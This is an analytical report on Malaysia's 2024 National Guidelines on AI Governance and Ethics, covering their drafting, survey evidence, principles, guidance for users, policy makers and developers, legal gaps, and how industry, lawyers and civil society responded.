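# Malaysia's 2024 National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics (AIGE)

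## From the AI roadmap to the launch, 2021 to September 2024

Malaysia's Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MOSTI) released the National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics (AIGE) on 20 September 2024. The guidelines give advice on the responsible use of artificial intelligence in more than 130 pages, with separate parts for end users, policy makers and developers. Their seven principles are fairness; inclusiveness; transparency; accountability; privacy and security; reliability, safety and control; and the pursuit of human benefit and happiness. The guidelines are voluntary. Malaysia had no statute specific to AI (Mohd Sharef, 2025, *Malaysia Advancing with AI at the fore*), and MOSTI hoped that organisations would adopt the principles alongside the laws that already bound them.

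MOSTI, the ministry for research and technology policy, funds research and development, supports technology trials and writes the country's science plans. Chang Lih Kang became its minister in December 2022 and held the office when the guidelines came out. The newer Ministry of Digital, under Gobind Singh Deo, looks after the digital economy and the government's own use of technology, and has housed a National AI Office since 2024. MOSTI's guidelines address everyone in the country. In February 2025 Gobind presented a separate set of AI guidelines for civil servants, which his ministry's National Digital Department had written, according to The Star's *Public sector AI adaptation guidelines launched* (2025).

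The ministries' roles always overlapped, though. MOSTI lists the Ministry of Digital among the contributors to the AIGE, and the National AI Office's *Practical Guide* to AI governance refers readers to MOSTI's seven principles.

### The roadmap and the seven principles

The guidelines carry out one item of a larger plan, MOSTI's *Malaysia National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021-2025 (AI-Rmap)* (2021). MOSTI, Universiti Teknologi Malaysia (UTM) and the technology-industry association PIKOM developed the roadmap, and Adham Baba, the minister at the time, signed its foreword. According to the Asia Society, a non-profit based in New York, the roadmap was drafted between December 2020 and March 2021. MOSTI launched it in August 2022.

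The AI roadmap said that Malaysia had no central structure for coordinating AI governance and that most agencies planned their AI work in isolation. Governance was the first of its six strategies. One initiative under that strategy, on putting AI principles into practice, had among its targets an "AI Code of Ethics & Guideline", a benchmarking study and two international conferences. By the time MOSTI wrote the preamble to the AIGE, the code had become the national guidelines, one of two action plans under the roadmap. The other was what the ministry calls the institutionalisation of responsible AI.

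According to a March 2021 presentation reproduced by the Asia Society, officials originally planned to draft the code in 2021 and 2022, then finalise and distribute it in 2023 and 2024. The AIGE was therefore on schedule, regardless of any changes to its launch date in the last six months. The roadmap assigned the code to the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation (MDEC), a government agency, but MOSTI eventually published it. MDEC instead helped write the public-sector guidelines.

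The seven principles also come from the roadmap, which covers them on a single page with a short paragraph for each. The roadmap links the last principle, human benefit and happiness, to a goal in MDEC's proposed National AI Framework, which the Asia Society described as still unreleased. MOSTI says the seven principles align with those of UNESCO, the OECD and the European Commission.

It is hard to establish how much each of these shaped the Malaysian list, but the dates narrow it down. The OECD's AI principles and the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI both date from 2019, well before the drafting began. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted their Recommendation on the Ethics of AI on 23 November 2021, eight months after the drafting period that the Asia Society gives and nine months before the launch. MOSTI writes in the AIGE that the government introduced the seven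 principles to support the UNESCO text. That may be true of the launch, but it can be true of the first draft only if the drafters had worked from UNESCO's preparatory versions.

MOSTI also cites the guide on AI governance and ethics that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) approved in February 2024. ASEAN (2024) offers practical advice to organisations that design or deploy "traditional" AI commercially, and aims to bring the region's national frameworks closer together. It came too late to influence the roadmap or the principles, but it could have informed the AIGE, which was then in draft.

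The Asia Society criticized the roadmap for using terms such as explainability and human-centricity without clarifying what they would mean in Malaysia. National guidelines were the obvious place to clarify them.

### The perception survey

MOSTI justifies the guidelines partly with a 2021–2022 survey of how stakeholders perceived AI. The survey had 800 respondents in the Klang Valley, the urban region around Kuala Lumpur. According to the caption, 250 were government staff; the others seem to have come from industry and associations. Of the respondents, 84% disagreed that AI systems were secure, and 92% disagreed with an item about the review of AI policy. MOSTI concludes that many people were worried about the safety of AI, and presents the guidelines as a way to gain their trust.

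The sample cannot support a conclusion about people in general. It covers one metropolitan area and, as far as the caption shows, includes no ordinary members of the public, although end users are the first of the three audiences the guidelines address. MOSTI does not explain how it selected respondents or give a response rate or a breakdown by group. The wording is also a problem, because the policy item, "Study, review and update related AI policies and regulations", is not a statement that anyone can agree or disagree with. A respondent who disagreed might have meant that the government had not done this or that it should not.

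Comparing the figures with the MOSTI roadmap reveals a more serious difficulty. In a 2021 survey for the roadmap, organisations rated their progress on each of a list of AI governance measures as none, initial, partial or full. Four of those measures correspond to the four items in the AIGE.

| Item | Roadmap survey: "full" implementation | AIGE: "agree" | AIGE: "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems are secure | 16.3% | 16% | 84% |
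| Transparency in protecting users' privacy | 16.3% | 16% | 84% |
| Study, review and update of AI policies | 7.8% | 8% | 92% |
| Dedicated AI task force or committee | 12.8% | 13% | 87% |

All four figures match, which is probably not a coincidence. Whoever prepared the AIGE chart most likely took the roadmap's numbers, relabelled full implementation as agreement, and counted every other answer as disagreement. If so, the 84% who supposedly thought AI insecure consist of 46% whose organisations had started or partly finished securing their AI systems and 38% who reported having done nothing.

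This does not explain the 800 respondents. The roadmap survey collected 173 valid answers, 77 from companies, 66 from government bodies and most of the rest from universities. A second, larger survey is very unlikely to have produced the same shares on the same four items.

If the figures do come from the roadmap, they measure how far organisations had got with their own AI governance in 2021 and are not evidence of public distrust. They still make a reasonable case for guidance, since only about one organisation in thirteen said it had fully reviewed its AI policies. But the survey predates the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so even from a sound measure of public opinion that year, MOSTI could have learned little about what Malaysians thought of AI by the time the guidelines appeared.

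### Drafters and consulted bodies

In his foreword to the AIGE, Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof singles out MOSTI, UTM and the working committee of the National Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence Committee (NBAIC), which MOSTI had set up to oversee its roadmaps for the two technologies. *Navigating the Future* (2024), an article that MOSTI supplied to the news site Malaysiakini in May 2024, also names an AI Governance and Ethics Task Force, but does not explain who sat on it or how it shared the work with the committee.

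The acknowledgement page lists the two ministries, then a team from UTM led by Aini Suzana Ariffin, an associate professor. She had also been involved early in the process, presenting the roadmap's governance strategy at a public meeting in March 2021. The page then lists about fifteen public bodies, including the communications regulator, the data protection department, the national cyber security agency, the Attorney General's Chambers, the standards department and the anti-corruption commission.

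The page also lists a representative each from Microsoft, Intel, Salesforce, the state oil company PETRONAS and several smaller Malaysian firms. MOSTI cited two of the smaller firms, WISE AI and Anhsin Technology, in its May 2024 article as examples of AI put to good use. Three industry associations took part: PIKOM, which had helped to develop the roadmap; the Asia Internet Coalition, which represents large internet companies; and the US-ASEAN Business Council, which represents American companies in the region.

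By contrast, the list has one name from the Federation of Malaysian Consumers Associations (FOMCA) and Jun-E Tan from the Khazanah Research Institute, a policy research body. The remaining entries are an AI society and a handful of academics, including Jaspal Kaur Sadhu Singh of Canterbury Christ Church University in the United Kingdom, whose work on an ethical framework for Malaysia is cited in the guidelines.

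The state and the technology industry are well represented, but people affected by AI systems are hardly represented at all. The page lists no trade union, no digital rights or human rights organisation, no association of patients or disabled people, and no body that speaks for Sabah or Sarawak, the two states on Borneo. The ministries of health and education are also missing, although both fields are among the roadmap's priorities. Fadillah's foreword thanks "civil society organisations", but the plural seems to be an overstatement. Acknowledgements are a weak measure of influence, because they do not record what people argued for or whether the drafters listened, and others may have commented through the public consultation. But the roadmap had promised a partnership of government, academia, industry and society, and society is plainly the least represented of the four here.

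### Comments left in the text

Section 2.7 of the AIGE, which defines the seven principles, contains passages that read like reviewers' comments on a draft, apparently left in by mistake from the consultation. They appear in the copy on the website of Universiti Pendidikan Sultan Idris, a Malaysian public university. The sentence "We would appreciate the clarification on how these additional values will be integrated" appears below the definition of privacy and security. The writer then objects that the meaning of the principles varies from section to section, and proposes a single, detailed explanation of each, modelled on the UNESCO recommendation. The comment interrupts another sentence, whose second half appears at the end of the paragraph.

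The previous page has a shorter version of the same objection, followed by an argument about liability. According to this argument, developers often make customisable tools for low-risk purposes, while their customers control what data goes in and how the output is used. Business suppliers "like Salesforce" may be unable to see what customers do with their data. Each party in the supply chain should therefore carry obligations in proportion to its role and control. This is a respectable position in AI policy, but it also benefits a company that sells software to other businesses. Because the national guideline doesn't attribute the argument, a reader would take it for the government's own view.

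The repository of Canterbury Christ Church University, Sadhu Singh's employer, holds a second copy of MOSTI's *The National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics*. Someone has copy-edited this version, correcting the spelling of the prime minister's name and the numbering of a figure. The reviewers' remarks and the Salesforce passage are still there, so they are not an accident of a single file. Under the privacy principle, the editor smoothed a sentence that a comment had broken but left the comment in.

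Both copies come from university servers, however, and neither shows what the edition on MOSTI's own website contains. The copies also don't name the author of the comments. Salesforce seems the likely author of the passage that mentions it, since one of its employees is listed on the acknowledgement page, but an industry association could have written it on Salesforce's behalf. Only the consultation submissions could show who wrote the comments.

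In both copies, the drafters pasted in the objection about inconsistent definitions without fixing the inconsistency. Other details also suggest haste. The survey chart still includes the statement that the guidelines "are expected to be launched in March 2024", and the placeholder "(name)" appears twice on a page about public-awareness programmes.

### The moving launch date

That March date was the first of several expected launch dates. MLex's *Malaysia publishes draft guidelines for AI governance and ethics* reported that MOSTI had published a draft for public comment. In March 2024, MOSTI held a consultation with the Malaysia Productivity Corporation through the government's online consultation portal. News outlets reported that month that the guidelines would launch in April.

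The launch did not take place in April. On 9 August Chang told reporters in George Town that it would take place in December, according to The Star's *AI code of ethics to be launched this year, says Minister*. He explained that MOSTI was still fine-tuning the text with the Ministry of Digital, the Cabinet had yet to approve it, and the ministry needed a day when the prime minister or his deputy was free.

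Two weeks later, the launch date had moved up by about three months. The Sun Daily's *MOSTI to launch AIGE framework next month* (2024) quoted Chang on 24 August as promising a launch on 19 September, with Fadillah presiding. Chang did not explain the change in that report, though he spoke of numerous complaints about scammers using AI for profit. Fadillah was evidently now available, and the Cabinet had presumably given its approval or was about to. The launch took place a day late, on Friday 20 September, and MOSTI's press release (2024) does not explain the delay.

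The launch was at the Putrajaya Marriott Hotel. Gobind gave the opening speech, according to Malaysiakini's *Launch of AIGE Guidelines* (2024), another text that MOSTI supplied. He cited a report by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 84% of Malaysian knowledge workers used generative AI, against 75% worldwide. Chang spoke about biased decisions, privacy violations and jobs lost to automation, and told the media that the guidelines would be a reference, not a legal requirement, as The Star's *AIGE to serve as initial reference for industries, AI players* (2024) reported. MOSTI called the AIGE a living document and invited sectors to write their own, more specific rules.

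Fadillah then launched the guidelines. He linked them to the Rukun Negara, the five national principles proclaimed in 1970, and said that safety, privacy, freedom and human rights must take priority in the use of AI. According to The Edge Malaysia (2024), he also warned that although AI might create jobs, it could replace human labour in certain sectors, and said the country would have to plan carefully to give workers the skills they needed.

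## What the guidelines ask of users, policy makers and developers

The first two sections of MOSTI's *The National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics* explain AI and define the seven principles. The third applies the principles to end users (Part A), policy makers (Part B) and developers (Part C).

### The seven principles

Section 2.7.3, which has the main definitions, describes fairness as designing AI to avoid bias or discrimination against its "target users", taking account of age, gender, religion, ethnicity and similar factors. This wording leaves a gap because the people a system harms are often not its users. For example, bank staff use the system that scores a loan application, but the result affects the applicant.

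Under the principle of reliability, safety and control, developers should test systems robustly and make them fail-safe by default. People must keep ultimate control of autonomous systems, especially where lives are at stake. On privacy and security, MOSTI asks for consent "where necessary", protection of data throughout the system's life, and no unlawful or discriminatory use of people's data against them. On inclusiveness, it asks for inclusive development techniques, tools that meet the needs of vulnerable groups, and diversity among developers and decision makers.

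Under the accountability principle, developers, owners and other "AI actors" are answerable for a system's success or failure. At the design stage, they should consider the system's purpose, the capability of the technology, its quality and reliability, and any sensitive users. They should also comply with "AI Acts", although Malaysia had no such act at the time.

Transparency is the most specific principle. It applies mainly where AI is part of a decision, and it has five elements:

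- disclosure that an AI system is involved in the decision
- the system's intended purpose
- the training data, including historical and social biases in it and the checks on its quality
- how the system is maintained and assessed
- the ability to challenge its decisions

MOSTI does not say who should receive these disclosures. A bank could arguably comply by informing its regulator and telling the applicant nothing.

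The last principle, human benefit and happiness, includes three forms of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision, as when a loan officer reviews each refusal. With a human on the loop, people can intervene during design and then monitor the system, for instance by tracking refusal rates. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides when and how to use it, including whether to use it for loans. The wording closely follows the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines but omits their warning that intervening in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. MOSTI also does not say which form suits which kind of system.

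### The Rukun Negara, the Constitution and Islam

MOSTI then ties the principles to the Rukun Negara. It pairs belief in God with fairness, so developers should prevent bias based on religion. It also pairs loyalty to King and country with transparency; supremacy of the Constitution and the rule of law with safety, inclusivity and human control; and courtesy and morality with human dignity and privacy. Some of these pairs are strained. For example, loyalty here also covers national security, and a government protecting national security will often want less transparency.

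The Federal Constitution prevails over the principles wherever they conflict. This would be true of any voluntary guideline, but it could affect how the fairness principle applies. Article 153 of the Constitution protects the special position of Malays and the natives of Sabah and Sarawak, and lets the government reserve scholarships, public-service posts and licences for them. An AI system that applied such a quota would treat people differently by ethnicity, which the fairness principle seems to rule out. The Constitution would prevail in that case, which MOSTI does not discuss.

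Another page presents an Islamic perspective, and no other religion has its own page. In this view, humans are God's vicegerents (*khalifah*) and answer for how they use the resources He provides. Islam accepts technological progress, but people must keep authority over AI and use it for the public good. The page mentions autonomous weapons and care for the environment as moral challenges, but it gives developers little to act on beyond the seven principles.

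### Part A: end users

MOSTI says that consumers "must" have certain rights concerning AI. They should know when an algorithm uses their personal information to make an offer or a decision, or passes it to third parties. They may object and receive an explanation, have personal data deleted, and deal with a human instead of AI. They may also seek compensation for damage, complain to a supervisory authority, and take legal action, including as a group. Developers and deployers must set up systems that make these rights available.

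Yet the guidelines are voluntary, and no consumer can sue on them. The introduction to the list describes the principles as a foundation for how government and enforcement agencies should approach AI, and Fadillah's foreword mentions passing laws that use several of these rights. The list is best read as a plan for future legislation. If so, it is in the wrong part of the guidelines, because a consumer who reads that she "must have the right" to a human could easily believe she already has it.

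The guidelines then list eight policy proposals, also meant for lawmakers. These include defining generative AI in law, requiring companies to disclose its use, setting accuracy standards for its output and establishing liability for harmful content.

The only advice on what end users should do themselves is in the list of dos and don'ts. MOSTI advises them to protect their personal data, keep their AI skills current, and avoid hype, unreliable sources and overdependence on AI. It also advises them to invest in AI and carry out impact assessments, which is odd advice for individual users. Much of the list reappears in Part C for companies, so the drafters probably adapted a business checklist. The list has nothing specific on recognising AI scams, although Chang had complained of scammers when he announced the launch date.

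One problem is that the term "end user" covers too much. MOSTI described end users in its launch press release as the public or users, but the guidelines also include manufacturers, government agencies and banks that use AI. A bank and a customer it turns down are therefore both end users, and no part of the guidelines addresses organisations that use AI on other people. The National AI Office later fixed this in its guide by separating the deployer, who uses an AI system, from the end user, who interacts with it.

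### Part B: policy makers

The term "policy makers" is similarly broad, covering regulators, government agencies, industry associations and companies that set rules for their own supply chains. MOSTI names PETRONAS, the telecommunications company Celcom, PIKOM and the manufacturers' federation as examples.

The guidelines ask policy makers to turn the principles into rules. MOSTI suggests certification standards for reliability, regular audits for bias, stronger data protection laws, mandatory explanations of algorithms and a legal framework that assigns responsibility. A ministry could work towards all of these, while a trade association can write a code or audit its members but cannot strengthen data protection law. The guidelines do not sort the tasks by who has the power to do them.

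MOSTI adapted the risk table from a 2023 European Parliament explainer on the EU AI Act, but the result is inconsistent. The table's introduction names four risk levels (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal), while the table merges the last two and has only three. Unacceptable risk includes social scoring, manipulation of vulnerable people and real-time remote biometric identification. High risk covers AI in products, biometrics, critical infrastructure and border control. Users of low-risk systems need to know that they are dealing with AI.

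But the low-risk group also includes AI that can "understand emotions, and recognize faces", so facial recognition appears at both ends of the scale. The EU Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with narrow exceptions, and treats most other uses of it as high-risk. It also treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which the Malaysian table leaves out. A regulator who relied on the table alone could seriously misjudge the risks of emotion recognition and credit scoring.

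MOSTI also provides a sample checklist for policy makers to adapt. Some entries are usable, such as audits of training data and protection for whistleblowers. However, the rows for reliability and privacy are identical. They list encryption, monitoring of critical infrastructure and contingency plans, but don't mention consent or personal data. Under human benefit, policy makers are told to require "an autonomous system to determine human rights and well being". Read literally, this would let a machine decide what those are, which can hardly be the intended meaning.

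Finally, Part B proposes an independent advisory body, subject to a feasibility study. It would advise ministries, set ethical guidelines, mediate between the public and developers, and represent Malaysia abroad. It would also monitor compliance and intervene to protect the public interest, which goes well beyond advice. MOSTI does not say what powers it would have, who would appoint its members or who would pay for it, so its independence from commercial and political interests is only an aim.

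### Part C: developers and suppliers

In Part C, the most practical of the three, MOSTI asks developers to follow a governance process. They first gather representative data, label it accurately and protect it. They then choose a model, train it, validate it on separate data and deploy it. They explain its limits to users, watch for changes in the data and for biased predictions, and build an emergency shut-off for unexpected behaviour. They also measure performance against ethical metrics, analyse risks, act on feedback, document the process and report on the system to users, regulators and the public.

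A second account divides the work into four stages: design and data collection, testing, deployment, and monitoring. It lists software tools and metrics for each stage. The lists alone would not be enough for a novice, and a competent developer would already know most of what is in them.

The guidance on risk is weaker. The first question in a six-step exercise, adapted from the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is how a system could affect "national or homeland security". Later steps cover how an adversary could exploit it. These questions suit a border-control system, but they would not help a developer find out whether a school chatbot gives children bad advice. For broader impact assessments, MOSTI points to templates from a technology lawyers' association, the Japanese government and a European expert group.

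The performance indexes have a similar problem. The safety examples include the crime rate, vehicle safety ratings and an environmental index of air and water quality. Those for happiness include Gross National Happiness and a "Happy City Index". These measure countries, cities or cars, and hardly any single AI system could change them.

MOSTI addresses a problem that many ethics guidelines ignore, in which a contractor must follow a client's specification that does not mention responsible AI. MOSTI advises the contractor to explain the risks to the client and negotiate clauses on ethical guidelines, transparency and accountability. This is sensible, because a contract is one of the few ways to make voluntary principles binding. A model clause would have made the negotiation easier, but the guidelines do not include one.

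Part C ends with four company cases, each matching the company's product to the seven principles. WISE AI verifies the identity of new customers for banks and other firms, using face recognition and scans of identity cards. PETRONAS runs a data platform with AI search and chat for its staff. Anhsin Technology makes chatbots for schools, parents and pupils. TIME dotCom sells cloud infrastructure.

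The cases read like marketing, and staff of all four companies appear on the acknowledgement page. WISE AI reports "no bias" in its data collection and modelling, and Anhsin makes a similar claim, but neither gives results by group. WISE AI does cite outside certification of its face recognition and its checks against fake faces. It also offers "FAR<5%" as an example of best practice. If FAR means the false acceptance rate, as it usually does in biometrics, this would allow almost one impostor in twenty to pass. TIME dotCom counts free data transfer as fairness. Anhsin's product was still "pending MOSTI approval" when MOSTI presented it as a demonstration. Other developers could have learned from a failure, a complaint or a decision not to use AI, but none of the companies describes one.

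### A bank refuses a loan

MOSTI's list of ethical issues includes customers demanding to know why an AI refused them credit.

Under Part A, the bank's customer should know that an algorithm was involved, receive an explanation, and be able to object, speak to a human, complain and claim compensation for damage. Part B asks the regulator, in this case the central bank, Bank Negara Malaysia, to require explanations of the algorithm and its data sources and to have the training data audited. Part C asks the developer to use representative data, test for bias, explain the system's limits and provide a way to raise grievances. An outside vendor should try to have these duties written into its contract with the bank.

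The developer would soon need more guidance. The suggested fairness measures include income group, yet a lender has to take income into account. They also include demographic parity and calibration. Demographic parity means the bank approves the same share of applicants in each group. Calibration means a predicted default risk of 10% corresponds to a 10% default rate in every group. If the groups default at different rates, a bank that applies one cut-off to calibrated scores will usually approve different shares of them. MOSTI mentions trade-offs but does not say which measure should take priority.

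The customer could enforce very little of Part A. According to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*, Malaysia had no specific rules on automated decisions at the end of 2024, and only the general principles of the Personal Data Protection Act 2010 applied. Under these, the bank must tell her what it does with her data, give her access to it and keep it accurate. That could help if the refusal rested on a wrong figure.

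Her position improved somewhat on 30 April 2026, when the Personal Data Protection Commissioner issued a guideline on automated decisions (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *PDP Commissioner launches Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment*, 2026). According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Launch of Personal Data Protection Guideline for Automated Decision-Making and Profiling*, it covers decisions on eligibility for credit. The bank should tell customers about automated decision-making, and its notice may describe the types of decision, the reasons for them and their consequences, though not trade secrets. As best practice, the bank should also avoid relying on AI as the sole factor and have trained staff review its use. But the Act still has no specific provision on automated decisions. The customer can withdraw her consent, and the bank must then stop processing her data, but this will not get her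 the loan.

Existing procedures give the right to complain more support. A bank customer would first go to the bank's complaints unit, and then to Bank Negara's contact service, BNMLINK, if she had no reply after 14 days or the reply was unsatisfactory, according to the Association of Banks in Malaysia (2026). Bank Negara requires banks to give updates at least every ten working days in complex cases and to tell customers where else they can seek redress, as Malay Mail (2025) reported. They can also go to the Financial Markets Ombudsman Service, but its brochure, FMOS (2025), excludes credit and underwriting as commercial decisions.

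So she can make the bank answer her complaint, but she probably cannot make anyone reconsider the refusal on its merits. Any claim to reasons specific to her case would have to come from Bank Negara's conduct rules, such as its policy on the fair treatment of consumers. The central bank revised that policy in March 2024, six months before the AIGE launched, according to Skrine's *Bank Negara raises the bar for Financial Services Providers*.

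### Shifting definitions and doubtful statutes

A bank that wanted to follow the guidelines would have to choose which definition of each principle to use, because the definitions differ between parts of the document.

| Principle | Section 2.7.3 | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Five elements for AI-assisted decisions | Openness about a company's use of personal data | Legal duties to explain algorithms and disclose data sources | Clear accounts of how a system works, its limits and its biases |
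| Accountability | Developers, owners and "AI actors" answer for success or failure | Responsibility settled during design and deployment | A legal framework that assigns responsibility | Developers answer for harm and provide redress |
| Privacy and security | Consent where necessary, protection throughout the life cycle | Informed consent, secure storage, defence against hacking | Stronger data protection laws | Compliance with privacy rules, protection of user data |

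Some of these differences are reasonable because different readers need different instructions. But the meaning of transparency also changes, from disclosing how AI makes decisions to disclosing what a company does with data. Part B also states that the privacy principle "should not be enacted under Responsible AI", which contradicts the rest of the document and may be another leftover comment.

Two law firms' summaries of the privacy and security principle do not mention personal data. Lee Hishammuddin Allen & Gledhill's *Insight into Malaysia’s Newly Launched AI Governance & Ethics Guidelines* summarises the principle as systems that perform as intended and resist unauthorised access. Rahmat Lim & Partners (2024) describe it as regular testing for safety and reliability.

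MOSTI acknowledges that the principles need operational definitions, but promises them only as the country's use of AI progresses. The National AI Office did not supply them in its later guide, where it calls its own definitions "broad". Until the principles have operational definitions, an auditor cannot establish whether a company complies with them.

MOSTI also leaves policy on generative AI, including intellectual property, to the next version, although ChatGPT was almost two years old at the launch and PETRONAS and Anhsin both use generative AI in their company cases. Part A nevertheless proposes detailed legal rules for the technology. MOSTI promises regular review but gives no date for the next version. By comparison, The Star reported that Gobind promised to collect feedback on the separate public-sector guidelines every three months.

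The list of supporting laws in Part B is the least reliable page. MOSTI introduces its 21 entries as laws relevant to "the adoption of AI principles", but one is the Adoption Act 1952, which governs the adoption of children. It may have been included because someone searched for the word "adoption".

Citing the "Social Inclusion Act 2014" is a worse mistake, because Malaysia does not appear to have enacted any such law. It is the only statute in the accompanying appendix without an Act number. The appendix gives it as the sole legal basis for inclusiveness, so no real statute supports that principle. The Persons with Disabilities Act 2008, an obvious candidate, is missing.

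Parliament had already repealed two of the other laws on the list. The Child Act 2001 replaced the Women and Girls Protection Act 1973, and the Malaysian Anti-Corruption Commission Act 2009, which is also listed, replaced the 1997 anti-corruption law. The list includes the Consumer Protection Act twice, and it includes the Malaysian Code on Corporate Governance, which is not a statute. MOSTI warns readers not to treat the list as an exclusive legal reference. The listed data protection, consumer and computer crime laws are relevant to AI, but a company would need a lawyer to separate them from the rest.

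## How industry, civil society and researchers responded, from September 2024

The day after the launch, Azree Nazri of Universiti Putra Malaysia's Institute of Mathematical Research, who was also president of the Artificial Intelligence Society Malaysia, called the AIGE a strong framework for responsible AI. But he objected that limiting it to government entities would weaken it, because private companies develop most AI (The Star, *Expert: Don't confine AI code of ethics to govt entities*). The AIGE's acknowledgement page lists an Azree Nazri, presumably the same man.

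His objection does not fit the text. MOSTI wrote Part C for private developers and suppliers, used four companies as examples, and said in its launch announcement on Malaysiakini that every industry player should adopt responsible AI practices. A contributor would be unlikely to miss this, so he may have meant that the government can instruct its own agencies to follow a guideline but can only ask companies. That would fit his proposal to offer tax breaks, grants and public recognition to firms that adopt the AIGE.

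Azree also compared the AIGE to an airspace law "without airports and airplanes", because Malaysia had no AI infrastructure of its own. He suggested that Malaysia consider the American idea of regulating models above a certain threshold of computing power, though such a threshold would cover few developers in a country that lacks the infrastructure to train large models.

In the same article, the cybersecurity consultant Fong Choong Fook called the AIGE the best set of regulations the government could have come up with. He thought AI was too fluid for anyone to legislate its ethics yet, and said an early code would let Malaysia build ethics in from the start.

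### Industry and its advisers

Chang said on 3 May 2025 that MOSTI had consulted industry players about the AIGE and that all of them had agreed to adhere to it, according to Malay Mail's *Science minister says no AI law for now* (2025). The Vibes' *AI Governance Guidelines set as interim regulatory reference* (2025) carried the same claim. Neither report names a company, states how many took part or explains what they agreed to do. Chang's words could refer to a signed pledge or to informal agreement at a meeting. Because the guidelines are voluntary, agreeing to them also commits a company to very little.

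The technology association PIKOM, which had helped with both the roadmap and the AIGE, published its own framework that month. *AI Ethics & Governance 2025* (2025) updates a policy PIKOM wrote in 2024. Its principles largely match MOSTI's, but it adds sustainability and has no separate principle for reliability and safety.

PIKOM is clearer than MOSTI about risk. It sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk, and puts financial decision-making in the high group, along with medical diagnosis, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. High-risk systems need testing and certification before deployment, continuous monitoring and mandatory human oversight. A bank that scores loan applications could therefore tell that its system is high-risk, which it could not tell from the risk table in the AIGE. PIKOM also covers generative AI, which MOSTI left to the next version of its guidelines.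 It wants companies to label or watermark AI-generated content and wants guidelines on who owns the copyright in it. But most of these entries are only a line or two long, and the call to "establish guidelines" doesn't specify what they should contain.

The appendix to PIKOM's framework lists national and regional initiatives, including ASEAN's digital masterplan and a "National AI Framework" for Malaysia, but not the AIGE. PIKOM may have overlooked it, so the omission does not prove disapproval, but the association was evidently not presenting its framework as a way for members to carry out MOSTI's guidelines. The Asia Internet Coalition and the US-ASEAN Business Council are also among the contributors, but that does not show that either supports the finished text.

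Lawyers mostly treated the AIGE as a preview of legislation. Skrine reported the minister's statement that the guidance was voluntary while the government developed laws. Lee Hishammuddin Allen & Gledhill told clients that it would be prudent to align with the AIGE now, to ease the transition when the laws came. Rahmat Lim & Partners (2024) called the guidelines "a solid starting point" that was not binding "at this juncture". Low Rui Thong, a trainee at Donovan & Ho, advised companies to follow developments under the AIGE but to look first to existing statutes on patents, copyright, personal data, contracts and computer crime.

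The consultancy Deloitte gave similar advice in *Malaysia's National Guidelines On AI Governance and Ethics (AIGE)*. It said that following the principles would prepare a business for possible regulation and strengthen public trust, then offered its own "Trustworthy AI" service. Consultants and law firms earn fees from compliance work, so they have a reason to recommend an early start.

The advice has held up only partly. When the National AI Office consulted on a bill in July 2026, it proposed five principles instead of seven (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026). The proposal keeps transparency, accountability and safety, but no longer gives fairness and inclusiveness their own headings. If a company had organised its compliance around MOSTI's list, that work would still be useful, but the company would have to reorganise it.

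Lawyers have used the AIGE as a statement of good practice where the law sets no requirement. The Malaysian chapter of a country guide by Legal 500, a directory of law firms, says that no statute generally requires human oversight of AI systems, but notes that the AIGE recommends it.

### Consumer and rights groups

In March 2024, while MOSTI was consulting on the draft AIGE, the Consumers' Association of Penang called for legislation like the EU AI Act, according to New Straits Times' *Navigating AI minefield* (2024). The association does not appear among the AIGE's contributors.

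The consumer federation FOMCA was also dissatisfied with a voluntary approach. In *Societal wellbeing in the AI age*, published in The Malaysian Insight on 30 May 2024, its deputy president, Paul Selva Raj, replied to an article by Chang that described three ways of regulating AI, based on rights, the state or the market. Selva Raj said that Malaysia was choosing a fourth, based on ethics, in which technology companies follow guidelines if they wish. He argued that this works only if the companies care about society's wellbeing, and he doubted that they did, citing their lobbying against mandatory rules in Europe and the United States. He wanted binding obligations on developers and deployers, and a task force with enough expertise to negotiate with large technology firms.

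Selva Raj's article contains a list of consumer rights that closely resembles the one in Part A of the AIGE, including its closing demand on developers and deployers. Several of his policy proposals also match those in Part A. He repeated these proposals, without the list of rights, in a shorter letter to the New Straits Times.

The resemblance is too close to be a coincidence. FOMCA may have submitted the passage to MOSTI during the drafting, or both may have taken it from a third text, since Selva Raj said that some of the proposals came from other jurisdictions. Either would explain why Part A reads like a plan for legislation, because FOMCA used the list to argue for a law.

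*Leading Regional AI Governance*, a policy paper published in November 2025, contains the most detailed criticism made after the launch (Naidu and kristin, 2025). Its contributors include the human rights group SUARAM, the open-data group Sinar Project and the Centre for Independent Journalism. MOSTI's acknowledgement page lists none of these three groups, but it does list Jun-E Tan of the Khazanah Research Institute, who reviewed the policy paper.

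Naidu and kristin argue that the AIGE and similar guidelines leave an "accountability vacuum". Organisations do not have to disclose risk assessments or commission independent audits before they deploy an AI system, and no body checks whether they follow the principles. They also criticise several ministries and agencies for pursuing overlapping AI initiatives without coordination. They once misname the AIGE as the "AI Governance Framework for the Enterprise", but the mistake does not affect their argument.

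The argument is strongest where the state itself uses AI. According to Naidu and kristin, the Ministry of Home Affairs has used machine learning to analyse 1.2 million criminal records and predict crime. Such a system could reproduce past bias in policing. Because the Personal Data Protection Act does not cover government bodies, someone the police wrongly singled out would have less protection than the refused bank customer, who can at least rely on the Act.

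Naidu and kristin still want to keep the AIGE. They propose that companies supplying AI to the government, and those running high-risk systems, complete an annual self-assessment based on the AIGE, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The companies would file it with a regulator and keep it ready for an audit. The paper also calls for an independent oversight body, a register of high-risk government systems and disclosure whenever a ministry uses an automated decision. The self-assessment would be the easiest of these to introduce, but the AIGE would be the weakest of the three documents to base it on, because a company that may choose between several definitions of transparency can hardly fail its own assessment.

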